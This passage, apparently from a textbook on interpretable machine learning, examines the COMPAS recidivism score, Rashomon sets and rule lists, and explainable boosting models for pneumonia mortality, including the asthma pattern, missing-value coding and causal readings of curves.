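1. Take a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no priors and no new arrest. His total is −1.526, which gives a probability of 17.9 percent.
2. Black defendants get an extra 0.477. An otherwise identical Black man has a total of −1.049, or 25.9 percent.
3. Divide the second probability by the first, which gives 1.45.

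This matches ProPublica's report that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other inputs. But the percentage depends on the starting probability. If both men have five priors, each adding 0.269 to the total, their probabilities are 45.5 and 57.3 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.26. Being under 25 adds 1.308 to the total, nearly three times as much as race does.

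### Same predictions, different inputs

An approximation can have high *fidelity*, meaning that its outputs closely match those of the original model, without using the same inputs. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large coefficient for race, but they deny that this shows COMPAS depends on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so its coefficient can reflect other factors that the regression omits or represents badly.

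They argue that ProPublica's regression represents age badly, and they reconstructed the effect of age in four steps.

1. According to the documentation, only a person's current age and age at first arrest can lower the raw score, the number that COMPAS converts to the scale from 1 to 10. Everything else can only raise it.
2. The lowest raw score at each age should therefore belong to people with a first arrest and no other risk factors.
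3. If the formula were linear in age, as the documentation says, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.
4. They form a curve instead, which falls fastest among the young.

The preprint of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), gives numbers for this curve. The general raw score falls by about 0.8 between the ages of 25 and 45, but ProPublica's regression treats everyone in that range as the same age. Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white ones. If that also holds within the band, the coefficient for race includes part of the effect of age. (The preprint wrongly describes ProPublica's regression as linear in age, which the published version corrects.)

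Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the general raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. The table shows the root mean squared error of each method.

| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

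Adding race as an input lowers the model's error by only 2 to 3 percent. Rudin and colleagues therefore suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race beyond its links with age and criminal history. But this test refits the model without race, and as in the hepatitis data, other inputs can stand in for the missing one. The size of the errors also shows how much information the researchers lacked, because COMPAS is a computer program with no random noise and a complete reconstruction would have almost no error. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, which they expect to be highly correlated with race. They call their conclusion a hypothesis that only the company could check.

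### What ProPublica's analysis does support

ProPublica wrote that race was "quite predictive of a higher score". This is a claim about the data, and it can be true whether or not the scoring formula uses race, just as body mass index can help predict the output of a mortality model that does not use it. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would resolve much of the objection to ProPublica's analysis. The analysis would still not fully adjust for age, because its regression uses only three age bands.

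ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on the regression. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants low risk. Anyone with the scores and the later records can count these errors without knowing the COMPAS formula.

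equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that these figures ignore the different rates of recidivism in the two groups. In ProPublica's tables, 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If a higher score means roughly the same risk in both groups, as it did here (63 and 59 percent of those with higher scores reoffended), the group with more recidivism will generally have more false alarms. Rudin and colleagues add that a model using nothing but age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The gap in error rates is therefore real, but it does not show whether the formula uses race. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important data-processing error in the two-year data sets, so the recidivism rates calculated from them call for some caution.

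Secrecy also prevents people from checking individual scores. One prisoner lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the mistake on his form but could not show that it had affected the score. If each of the form's 137 answers had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about three forms in four would contain at least one mistake. Rudin and colleagues also found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges whose violence score was 1, the lowest possible. They suspect that his data were wrong or incomplete, but they cannot rule out that the formula produces this score from correct data.

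### The Rashomon effect

The difficulty with COMPAS is not only that it is secret. Breiman described a similar problem for analysts who have all the data. With 30 inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models usually have nearly the same error. He gives three examples with errors within 1 percent of each other:

- inputs 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27
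- inputs 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22
- inputs 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28.

Only input 8 appears in two models, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Each regression is easy to read, but the inputs that matter differ from one to the next. Breiman found the same with other methods. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

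He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set of nearly equally accurate models is now called the Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it with three choices: a class F of candidate models, a reference model f₀, and a tolerance ε. If L(f) is the expected loss of model f, the set is

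R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε}.

They measure how much one model relies on an input, or a group of inputs, by a ratio:

MR(f) = (loss after shuffling the input) / (loss before shuffling).

Model reliance, MR(f), is permutation importance expressed as a ratio instead of a difference. A value of 1 means shuffling the variable leaves the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) among models in the Rashomon set.

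### Two rules for one secret score

Suppose a secret score rates 50 of 100 defendants as high risk. An outsider knows only which defendants are young and which have prior offences. Of the 50 high-risk defendants, 45 are young and 44 have priors. Of the 50 low-risk defendants, 5 are young and 5 have priors.

Rule A predicts a high score for everyone who is young and misclassifies 10 people. Rule B predicts a high score for everyone with priors and misclassifies 11. If the outsider shuffles the ages, rule A is wrong about half the time, so its reliance on youth is 5. Rule B ignores age, so its reliance on youth is 1.

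| | Rule A | Rule B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 10 | 11 | |
| Reliance on youth | 5 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Reliance on priors | 1 | 4.5 | 1 to 4.5 |
| Reliance on both, shuffled together | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 to 5 |

If the outsider accepts any rule with at most two more errors than rule A, the Rashomon set contains both rules, and a rule in the set can omit either input but not both. If the outsider allows no extra errors, only rule A qualifies, and priors appear not to matter. The range therefore depends on the tolerance, which the analyst chooses.

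The secret formula might rely on youth, on prior offenses, or on survey answers correlated with both. The two rules show how an outsider could predict the score, but not how the company calculates it.

### How much could COMPAS rely on race?

Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County. Their candidate models predicted a defendant's score from the person's similarity to 500 others. They allowed models up to about 10 percent more squared error than the reference model. They shuffled race and sex as one group, and age, number of priors and felony charge as another.

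| Inputs | Reference model | Lowest to highest reliance | 95 percent interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some accurate approximations of COMPAS therefore don't use race or sex, while for others, shuffling these two inputs raises the error by as much as 56 percent. This supports the objection to ProPublica's regression, since one accurate approximation that uses race proves little about whether COMPAS does. For the same reason, finding an accurate approximation that ignores race doesn't show that COMPAS ignores it. The ranges for the two groups of inputs do not overlap, so every accurate model in the class relies more on age, priors and the charge than on race and sex.

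To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one accurate model in their class relies on each group of inputs as much as COMPAS relies on those inputs or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. Outsiders cannot check this assumption. In simulations, the method gave reliable intervals when the form of the candidate models was moderately wrong, but not when it was very wrong. The upper limit of 3.61 also comes from restrictions on the model class, so COMPAS could rely on age, priors and the charge more than that.

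The 1.56 is for race and sex together, so it doesn't show how much an accurate model could rely on race alone. A low reliance on race also doesn't mean that race has no influence on the score. Fisher and colleagues note that if police arrest Black people disproportionately, the number of prior convictions partly reflects race. Shuffling race while leaving prior convictions unchanged doesn't measure this influence.

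### Three rules instead of 137 questions

Courts could avoid having to reconstruct a secret formula by using a model that they can read. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used an algorithm called CORELS to predict new charges within two years. It produced this list, in which the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction:

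1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new crime.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict a new crime.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict a new crime.
4. Otherwise, predict no new crime.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of wrong predictions) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth adding. CORELS chose from about 122 possible conditions, which form nearly 1.8 million ordered lists of three. It doesn't need to test every list, because later rules cannot correct a mistake made by an earlier one. If the errors and penalty of an unfinished list already add up to more than the total for the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards every list that begins that way. When no candidates remain, its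 best list is provably optimal for the training data.

The researchers used 6,907 records and repeatedly tested the lists on a held-out tenth of the data. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent, compared with 54 percent for always predicting no new crime. The difference between the lists and COMPAS amounts to about 35 people in the whole data set, so it is better to call them equally accurate.

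The comparison favours the lists in one respect, because CORELS learned from data on Broward County defendants, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use in many places. The lists also give only a yes or no, while COMPAS distinguishes ten levels of risk. Still, COMPAS's hundred-odd additional questions do not visibly improve accuracy here.

### Should courts use the short list?

Rudin argues for using interpretable models directly in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. A rule list needs no separate explanation, because a defendant can check it by hand and a judge can see what it leaves out. By contrast, judges may not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal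 Recidivism* (2020) adds that secret scores may violate defendants' right to due process.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

One reply is that companies need secrecy to profit from their research. Rudin and colleagues accept that Northpointe's work deserved some protection, but argue that academics will develop models for the courts for free. Another reply is that people would manipulate a public formula. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should improve only when the real risk falls. This is persuasive for age and past convictions, which defendants cannot easily change, but less so for survey questions, which they can answer falsely. A third reply is that finding models that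 are both accurate and readable takes expertise and difficult computation. Rudin agrees, but thinks the effort is justified when people's freedom is at stake.

None of these arguments makes the short list a good basis for policy. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are only predictive, not causal, and do not account for how harmful different errors are. Although the lists do not use race, they have racial gaps in error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A readable model makes such problems easier to discuss but does not remove them.

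A readable model is also only one member of a Rashomon set. When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping parts of the data, it returned several different lists, with three or four rules and varying age bands. None used race, although the algorithm could have chosen it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) shows a small decision tree for the same kind of prediction that uses age, priors and juvenile record. The rule list and the tree are both completely transparent, but only the rule list uses sex. For 19-year-olds with no priors, it predicts a new crime for a man but not for a woman, while the tree makes the same prediction for both if their juvenile records match.

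This choice can be an advantage. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) recommends searching the Rashomon set for a model that does not rely on race or sex, since every model in the set is nearly as accurate as the best one. The search may also show that no such model exists. However, a model that leaves out race and sex may still have unequal error rates, because it can use other inputs that are correlated with them.

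For small logical models, researchers can list the whole set instead of estimating its limits. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) does this for 2,003 nearly optimal rule sets (collections of if-then rules) on the COMPAS data. For each input, it calculates the lowest and highest reliance and the share of rule sets that include the input. The share adds information because two inputs can have the same range of reliance even if one appears in almost every accurate model and the other in only a few. A sample of 400 rule sets gave nearly the same shares as the full set, so a complete list may not always be necessary.

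These figures still depend on the class of models and the tolerance. The share also depends on how models are counted, since an input that the rules can express in many slightly different ways will appear in more models. A court that adopts one rule list can say exactly why it classified a defendant as high risk, but to say that an input matters for predicting recidivism in general, it would need to know whether the other accurate models also use that input.

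## Pneumonia risk: a model built to be read

The three-rule list for recidivism is easy to read because it ignores nearly everything about a defendant. A doctor judging a patient with pneumonia must weigh dozens of measurements, and the risk may rise, fall or level off as each one increases. An additive model can use all of them and remain readable because it sums one curve per input. The best-known example goes back to a project whose researchers decided not to use their most accurate model.

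### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. The 46 inputs, which medical experts had chosen from more than 250, covered each patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11 percent of the patients died.

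In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues recalled that neural networks had predicted these deaths best. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On one of the project's data sets, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the network led by only about 0.02.

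Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the hospital's decision. They took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. The death rates for all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other. Among the safest 30 percent, about 1,300 test patients, fewer than 1.5 percent died. One percentage point of that group is about 13 deaths, so the methods may not have been equally safe, but the network's advantage on these patients was not decisive.

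One of the eight methods learned if-then rules, such as predicting death when systolic blood pressure is below 60. On one of the data sets, it learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below that of pneumonia patients in general. Hospitals that used a model with this pattern to decide admissions could have sent asthmatic patients home.

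The team assumed the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

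This choice had a drawback, because a less accurate model misjudges more patients. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, still stressed the practical importance of the highest possible predictive performance. The rule-based models were not especially easy to read either, since they contained 204 rules on average and someone still had to notice the one about asthma.

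### Fitting one curve at a time

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. Its form is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the probability of death, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two. Improved versions of this model are now called explainable boosting machines, or EBMs. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, and Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the fitting procedure.

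1. Start with flat curves. Fit a small decision tree to the model's current errors, using age alone, and add a small part of the result to the age curve.
2. Update the errors and do the same with the next input. After the last input, return to the first, and repeat the cycle many times.
3. Freeze the curves and calculate the residuals, the errors that remain.
4. Score every pair of inputs by how well a joint term could match the residuals. With 46 inputs there are 46 × 45/2 = 1,035 pairs.
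5. Fit joint terms for the best pairs in the same cyclic way. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on held-out parts of the training data, chose ten pairs for the pneumonia model.
6. Repeat the fitting on many random samples of the patients and average the resulting curves. This is called bagging. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds and drew error bars one standard deviation above and below each curve.

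A toy example shows why the pairs come last. Suppose a risk score is 1 for old patients with cancer and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations of old or young, with or without cancer, are equally common. This score has the same form as the tree that added $40,000 for high-income districts near the coast. The best model without a joint term starts at 0.25, adds 0.25 for old patients and subtracts 0.25 for young ones, then does the same for patients with and without cancer. The residuals are 0.25 for patients who are old and have cancer, −0.25 for patients with only one of the two, and 0.25 for patients with neither. They average zero among the old, the young, those with cancer and those without, so no change to either curve can reduce the squared error, but a joint term removes it completely.

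The final pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 heat maps. The table shows the results on the test patients.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.857 |

With about 470 deaths in the test set, each of these figures has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Comparisons on the same patients are more precise, but the results are better evidence that the additive model was as good as the forest than that it was better. Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of its curves. The regression used ranges that medical experts had defined for each measurement, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

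### Reading the terms

Each term adds points to a patient's score or subtracts them, and the total converts to a probability. An average risk of 10 percent corresponds to a total of −2.2. The age curve contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If the other terms contribute nothing, a patient under 50 has a total of −2.47, or a risk of 7.8 percent, and an 86-year-old has a total of −1.85, or a risk of 13.6 percent.

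The curves and maps are therefore the dependence functions, and drawing them takes no further calculation. Measuring a term's importance takes one more step. Caruana and colleagues suggest using the fall in AUC when the term is removed, the accuracy of the term by itself, or its largest contribution for any patient. EBM software commonly reports the average absolute contribution. These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a dangerous fever affects 2 percent of patients and adds one point to their scores. After centring, the term contributes 0.98 for them and −0.02 for everyone else, so its average absolute contribution is only 0.04. A ranking by averages would put the term near the bottom, although it more than doubles the predicted odds of death for patients with the fever. Caruana and colleagues prefer a combination of measures, especially for large models such as their hospital readmission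 model, which has more than 4,000 terms.

As in ProPublica's regression, an input's effect on the probability depends on the starting risk, even when the model has no joint term involving that input. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how the scale matters. The product x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not.

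The importance of an input can also differ between almost equally accurate EBMs. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained one to predict high incomes, and sex was the fourth most important input, with an average absolute contribution of 0.44. When they chose the training settings with a penalty for unequal predictions between the sexes, the AUC hardly changed, from 0.929 to 0.928, but sex fell to tenth, with a contribution of 0.14. The Rashomon effect therefore applies to EBMs, which are completely readable, as much as to rule lists.

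### Purifying the terms

An additive model with joint terms has a further ambiguity, because an analyst can move effects between the curves and the maps without changing any prediction. The table shows three ways to write the toy risk score for age and cancer.

| | Constant | Old / young | Cancer / none | Joint: both | Joint: one | Joint: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
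| Version B | 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Version C | 0.25 | 0.25 / −0.25 | 0.25 / −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

All three versions give a total of 1 to old patients with cancer and 0 to everyone else. But age has no effect of its own in version A, while old age adds a point in version B. Someone who read only the age curve would draw different conclusions from these two versions, even though they are the same model.

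Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by requiring a joint term to contain only what the separate curves cannot express, as in functional ANOVA. They call such a term a pure interaction. Version C meets this requirement, and an analyst can convert version A into it in three steps.

1. Among old patients, the joint term averages 0.5. Subtract 0.5 from their joint values and add it to the curve for old age. The joint values are now 0.5 for old patients with cancer, −0.5 for old patients without it, and 0 for the young.
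2. Among patients with cancer, the joint term now averages 0.25, and among the others −0.25. Move these averages to the curve for cancer.
3. The age curve now averages 0.25. Move that to the constant.

If all combinations are equally common, one pass is enough. Otherwise the second step can shift the averages that the first step set to zero, so the analyst repeats both until every average is zero. Lengerich and colleagues found that the first pass moved almost everything in their tests. Strong correlation slows the later passes. If age and cancer had a correlation of 0.9 in the toy example, each later step would remove only a tenth of what remained.

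The averages depend on the mix of patients. If only a tenth of them had cancer, independently of age, the gap between old and young in the purified age curve would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. Lengerich and colleagues therefore ask analysts to state which distribution they used. Lengerich's group also compared several distributions on intensive care records. Fitting the curves before the pairs, as Caruana and colleagues did, leaves less to purify, and purification barely changed the age curve in a model fitted this way. It considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, because this input is part of many interactions. The shape of that curve near a level of 50 also depended on the chosen distribution.

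Models that fit curves and pairs together need purification more. When Lengerich and colleagues fitted two-level boosted trees to the California housing data, the unpurified map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive houses in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact but made some curves rougher, because it moved noise from the joint terms into them.

### Asthma

The new model repeated the old pattern, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk. Its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

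Another input complicates this reading. Cooper and colleagues list ten diseases, including asthma, and then a count of how many of the ten a patient has. Because the ten disease inputs determine the count exactly, the decomposition is not unique, as section two showed. An analyst could subtract 0.1 points from each disease's term and add 0.1 points per disease to the curve for the count. All ten disease terms would be lower, but every patient's total would stay the same. The predictions therefore determine how asthma compares with cancer or diabetes, but not whether the asthma term is above or below zero. That depends on how the fitting procedure happened to divide the points between the disease terms and the count.

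The asthma term by itself also compares two patients with the same number of diseases. The patient with asthma must have one fewer of the other nine, so the term shows the effect of having asthma *instead of* another disease, such as heart failure or cancer. To find the predicted effect of having asthma in addition to other diseases, a reader has to add the change in the disease-count curve, which generally rises over the first few diseases. The rule learner's finding avoids this problem because it compared asthmatic patients with pneumonia patients in general. So the asthma pattern is probably real, but the plot that made it famous is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

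### Age

The age curve is flat from 18 to 50, then rises slowly until about 66. After that it rises quickly, crosses zero at about 70, and levels off in the late eighties. It has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100.

Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump, where the error bars are fairly narrow, could reflect changes in activity and health insurance at retirement. The second jump may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact. The drop above 100 is probably not real, because very few patients are that old and the error bars are wide. Caruana later corrected it by forcing the curve never to fall with age, which is sensible but based on a belief about old age rather than on the data.

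A smoother model built from splines showed none of these details in the same data. Its AUC was closer to that of logistic regression, so at least some of the detail helps prediction, but this does not establish which details are real. The researchers recommend training on other samples to see whether the jumps persist. If they do, that would rule out chance but not an unmeasured cause such as insurance.

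The map for age and cancer needs the same care as the one for age and working hours in the census example, because it shows a correction to the age curve. Caruana and colleagues describe the risk for cancer patients as highest among the young and lower among those who get cancer later in life. But the map's colour scale covers 0.7 points, and the age curve rises by about 0.6 points between youth and old age, so adding the two leaves little or none of the decline.

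### Heart rate and missing values

The curve for heart rate is high below 30 beats a minute and above 125, and flat from 40 to 120. No patient in the data has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so the flat section is not evidence that risk is the same across the normal range. The recorded value is zero for 91 percent of patients.

Cooper and colleagues explain that the company that collected the records entered a zero both when a measurement was normal and when the medical record did not mention it. A healthy pulse of 80 and an unrecorded pulse are therefore identical in the data. The trees filled in the flat part of the curve between the values they had. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor that reported a pulse of 80 as 80 instead of zero, nearly every patient would fall in a region where the model had no training cases.

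The same coding affects blood urea nitrogen. Most patients have a value of zero, and the curve assigns them a low risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. That may be true, but many of these patients may have had the test with a normal result, and the data do not distinguish the two groups. Caruana now advises analysts to give missing values a separate code instead of filling them in, but in this case the distinction was lost before the analysts received the records.

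This is perhaps the clearest success of the glass-box model. Readers could not detect the problem from the AUC, because the test patients' records used the same coding, but a glance at the curve was enough for them to ask the right question.

### What the curves supplied

The asthma plot shows that the model lowers the risk score for asthma, but not why. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the project's doctors said the pattern was probably real. They suggested that asthmatic patients pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals then treat them as high-risk cases. None of the 46 inputs records the treatment or the delay before it, so the model could not have confirmed this explanation.

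The 1990s team could also have found the pattern without an additive model, by computing the neural network's partial dependence on asthma, which takes two predictions per patient. Doing the same for all the yes-or-no inputs would have been quick. The additive model's advantage is completeness, because partial dependence could miss an effect limited to, for example, asthmatic patients with diabetes, while any such effect in the additive model has to appear in one of its 56 plots.

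Caruana also points out that the pattern is an error only for some purposes. An insurer that wants to estimate how many patients will die under current care should keep the asthma term, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. The curves are the same in both cases, so judging whether the model is right also requires knowing what it will be used for.

### When a curve can be read causally

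If the curve for an input were its causal effect, a doctor could use it to predict what would happen if the input changed. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that partial dependence has the same formula as a standard method for estimating causal effects, Pearl's back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over all cases of E[Y | X = x, the other inputs].

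The left side is the average outcome if someone *set* X to x. A partial dependence curve estimates the right side when the model predicts the average outcome well. In an additive model without joint terms, each input's curve is its partial dependence on the scale of the score, apart from a constant. The two sides are equal under two conditions.

1. None of the other inputs is an effect of X.
2. The other inputs block every back-door path between X and Y, which roughly means that they account for all the common causes of the two.

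Zhao and Hastie say that a causal reading needs an accurate model, enough knowledge of the subject to defend the causal assumptions, and a suitable plot. A test set can check only the model's accuracy. They add that such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but do not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

The first condition fails for asthma. Asthma can cause wheezing, fast breathing and low blood oxygen, which are also inputs to the model. A curve that holds them fixed leaves out any harm that asthma does through them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) calls the remaining effect a natural direct effect, and defines a separate plot for the total effect, in which the other variables respond to the change. The two effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston housing data, Zhao and Hastie found that prices are higher further from the city's employment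 centres. But when they held the other inputs fixed in a random forest, the predicted price fell with distance. People seem to pay more for a short journey to work, but other features of central districts, such as crime, lower prices by more than the short journey raises them.

Even a perfect causal curve for asthma would not have shown the hospital whom to admit. Intensive care is a consequence of having asthma rather than a common cause of asthma and survival, so asthma may indeed have lowered the risk of death from pneumonia under the treatment policy of the time. The hospital needed to know the effect of sending a patient home. Treatment was not an input, and all 14,199 patients had been in hospital. The data therefore contain no outcomes of home treatment for patients with or without asthma, and every curve in the model describes risk under hospital care.

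Data on outpatients would help. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived a readable rule with five risk classes, also from 14,199 inpatients. It then tested the rule on 38,039 other inpatients and on a group of 2,287 patients that included some treated at home. This is a better test for the purpose, but if doctors had chosen the healthier patients for home treatment, it still would not show how the others would have fared at home.

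### Does deleting the asthma term repair the model?

Caruana and colleagues propose removing the asthma term, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged. It is less clear whether the edited model is safe for asthmatic patients.

Caruana recommends keeping inputs such as asthma during training, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing the terms afterwards. Dropping asthma before training can shift its effect onto correlated inputs. Suppose that in the data the score depends on asthma alone, which lowers it by 0.5, and that wheezing is equally common and has a correlation of 0.6 with asthma. If an analyst drops asthma from the data and refits the model, wheezing gets an effect of −0.3. Wheezing patients then look safer than they are, and the model has no asthma term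 that could alert a doctor. If the analyst keeps asthma during training, its term captures the entire effect, and deleting that term afterwards removes it.

In practice, boosting adjusts correlated inputs in turn and in small steps, so it tends to divide an effect between them. Deleting the asthma term then removes only asthma's share. In the pneumonia model, the terms for chronic lung disease, wheezing and the number of diseases could all contain part of the effect of intensive care, so anyone editing the model would have to judge each of them.

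Deleting the asthma term also sets its effect to zero, although the doctors believed that untreated asthma raises the risk. A positive value would be better, but the data do not provide one, so a doctor has to choose it. The usual test data cannot validate that choice, because the asthmatic patients in it received the same intensive care as those in the training data. An edited model that was safer for deciding admissions would probably score *worse* on that data. An editable model makes the repair easy to make and inspect, but finding out whether it worked requires evidence about patients who were treated differently.

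### Do people catch errors in a visible model?

The asthma story suggests that people notice mistakes when they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, registering their hypotheses in advance.

The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions with one exception, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. In the first experiment,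 the participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the simple model's two coefficients guessed its predictions more accurately than anyone else. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst, behind even the people with a black box. But people who saw the simple model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the eight-input black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

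To test whether people catch a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom made the predicted price far too high. The last column of the table compares how well people corrected such predictions when they could see the coefficients and when the model was a black box.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Correction with visible coefficients |
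|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | With or without a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. People who understood the model guessed correctly that it would predict a high price, and that guess was on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with a black box tended to assume that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. The fourth experiment left out the guessing, and visible coefficients still made people worse at correcting the price, so anchoring cannot be the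 whole explanation. The effect of the warning supports the distraction explanation.

The participants were members of the public working with one small regression, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts or other kinds of models may give different results. The participants also judged one apartment at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers examined the model itself before anyone used it and asked doctors about the asthma rule, which looked wrong. The experiments provide some indirect evidence that visible models help with that kind of inspection. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments would mislead the regression because they could read its coefficients, and they note that such cases would have been harder to find in a black box.

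A hospital could therefore have good reasons to let a few specialists study all 56 plots before it adopts the model, but not show the plots to every doctor at the bedside. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's details until someone requests them. When a patient has asthma, such a warning might help the doctor more than the curve would.

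## Heart-disease screening: whether readable models predict worse

In the pneumonia data, an additive model predicted deaths about as well as a random forest did, although Breiman had concluded in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. His main evidence was a comparison of random forests with single decision trees on ten data sets. The table shows five of the ten.

| Data set | Inputs | Classes | Forest's error | Single tree's error |
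|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 16 | 26 | 3.4% | 12.4% |
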